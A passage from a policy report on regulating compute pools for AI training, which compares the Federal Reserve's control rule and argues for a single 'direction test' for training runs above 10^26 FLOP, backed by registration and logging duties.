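The Federal Reserve examines the companies that control banks and receives regular financial reports from them. It based its business test on annual revenue and expenses because companies already calculate them. A compute regulator would start with much less. At a minimum, it would need a list of everyone with at least 5% of the votes or economic interest, every customer with at least 10% of the capacity, and quarterly chip-hours for each of those customers. Most of this exists in the pool company's share register, contracts and logs. The regulator would also need engineers who can interpret developers' own records of the jobs they run.

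### The case for a single test

The direction test alone identifies the example's only training run above 10^26 FLOP. Applying all eight parts of the illustrative definition gives the same result, which is a serious argument for omitting most of them.

A single test is also easier to follow. *Legal Considerations* warns that when a law's scope is unclear, companies may do more than it requires, or mistakenly do less and be punished, while the public pays for more litigation. Combined definitions also tend to grow. The Federal Reserve repeatedly refused exceptions to keep its rule simple, yet Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Reserve Final Rule for Determining “Control”* (2020) counts nine kinds of relationship in the rule's tiers.

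A legislature concerned only with the models that developers train should adopt the direction test and require operators to keep logs. But the test does not cover a pool that has not yet been used for training, so a legislature that wants to know about such pools in advance has to place a duty on someone before the first run.

Even then, the regulator could require the pool company to register itself, without looking for its controllers. This would work well for a company with staff, assets and a known address, but badly for a special-purpose company with no employees or a company with an obscure owner, such as Megaspeed. In those cases, the regulator would need to reach someone who can make the company produce its records, and could use a definition of controllers to identify that person.
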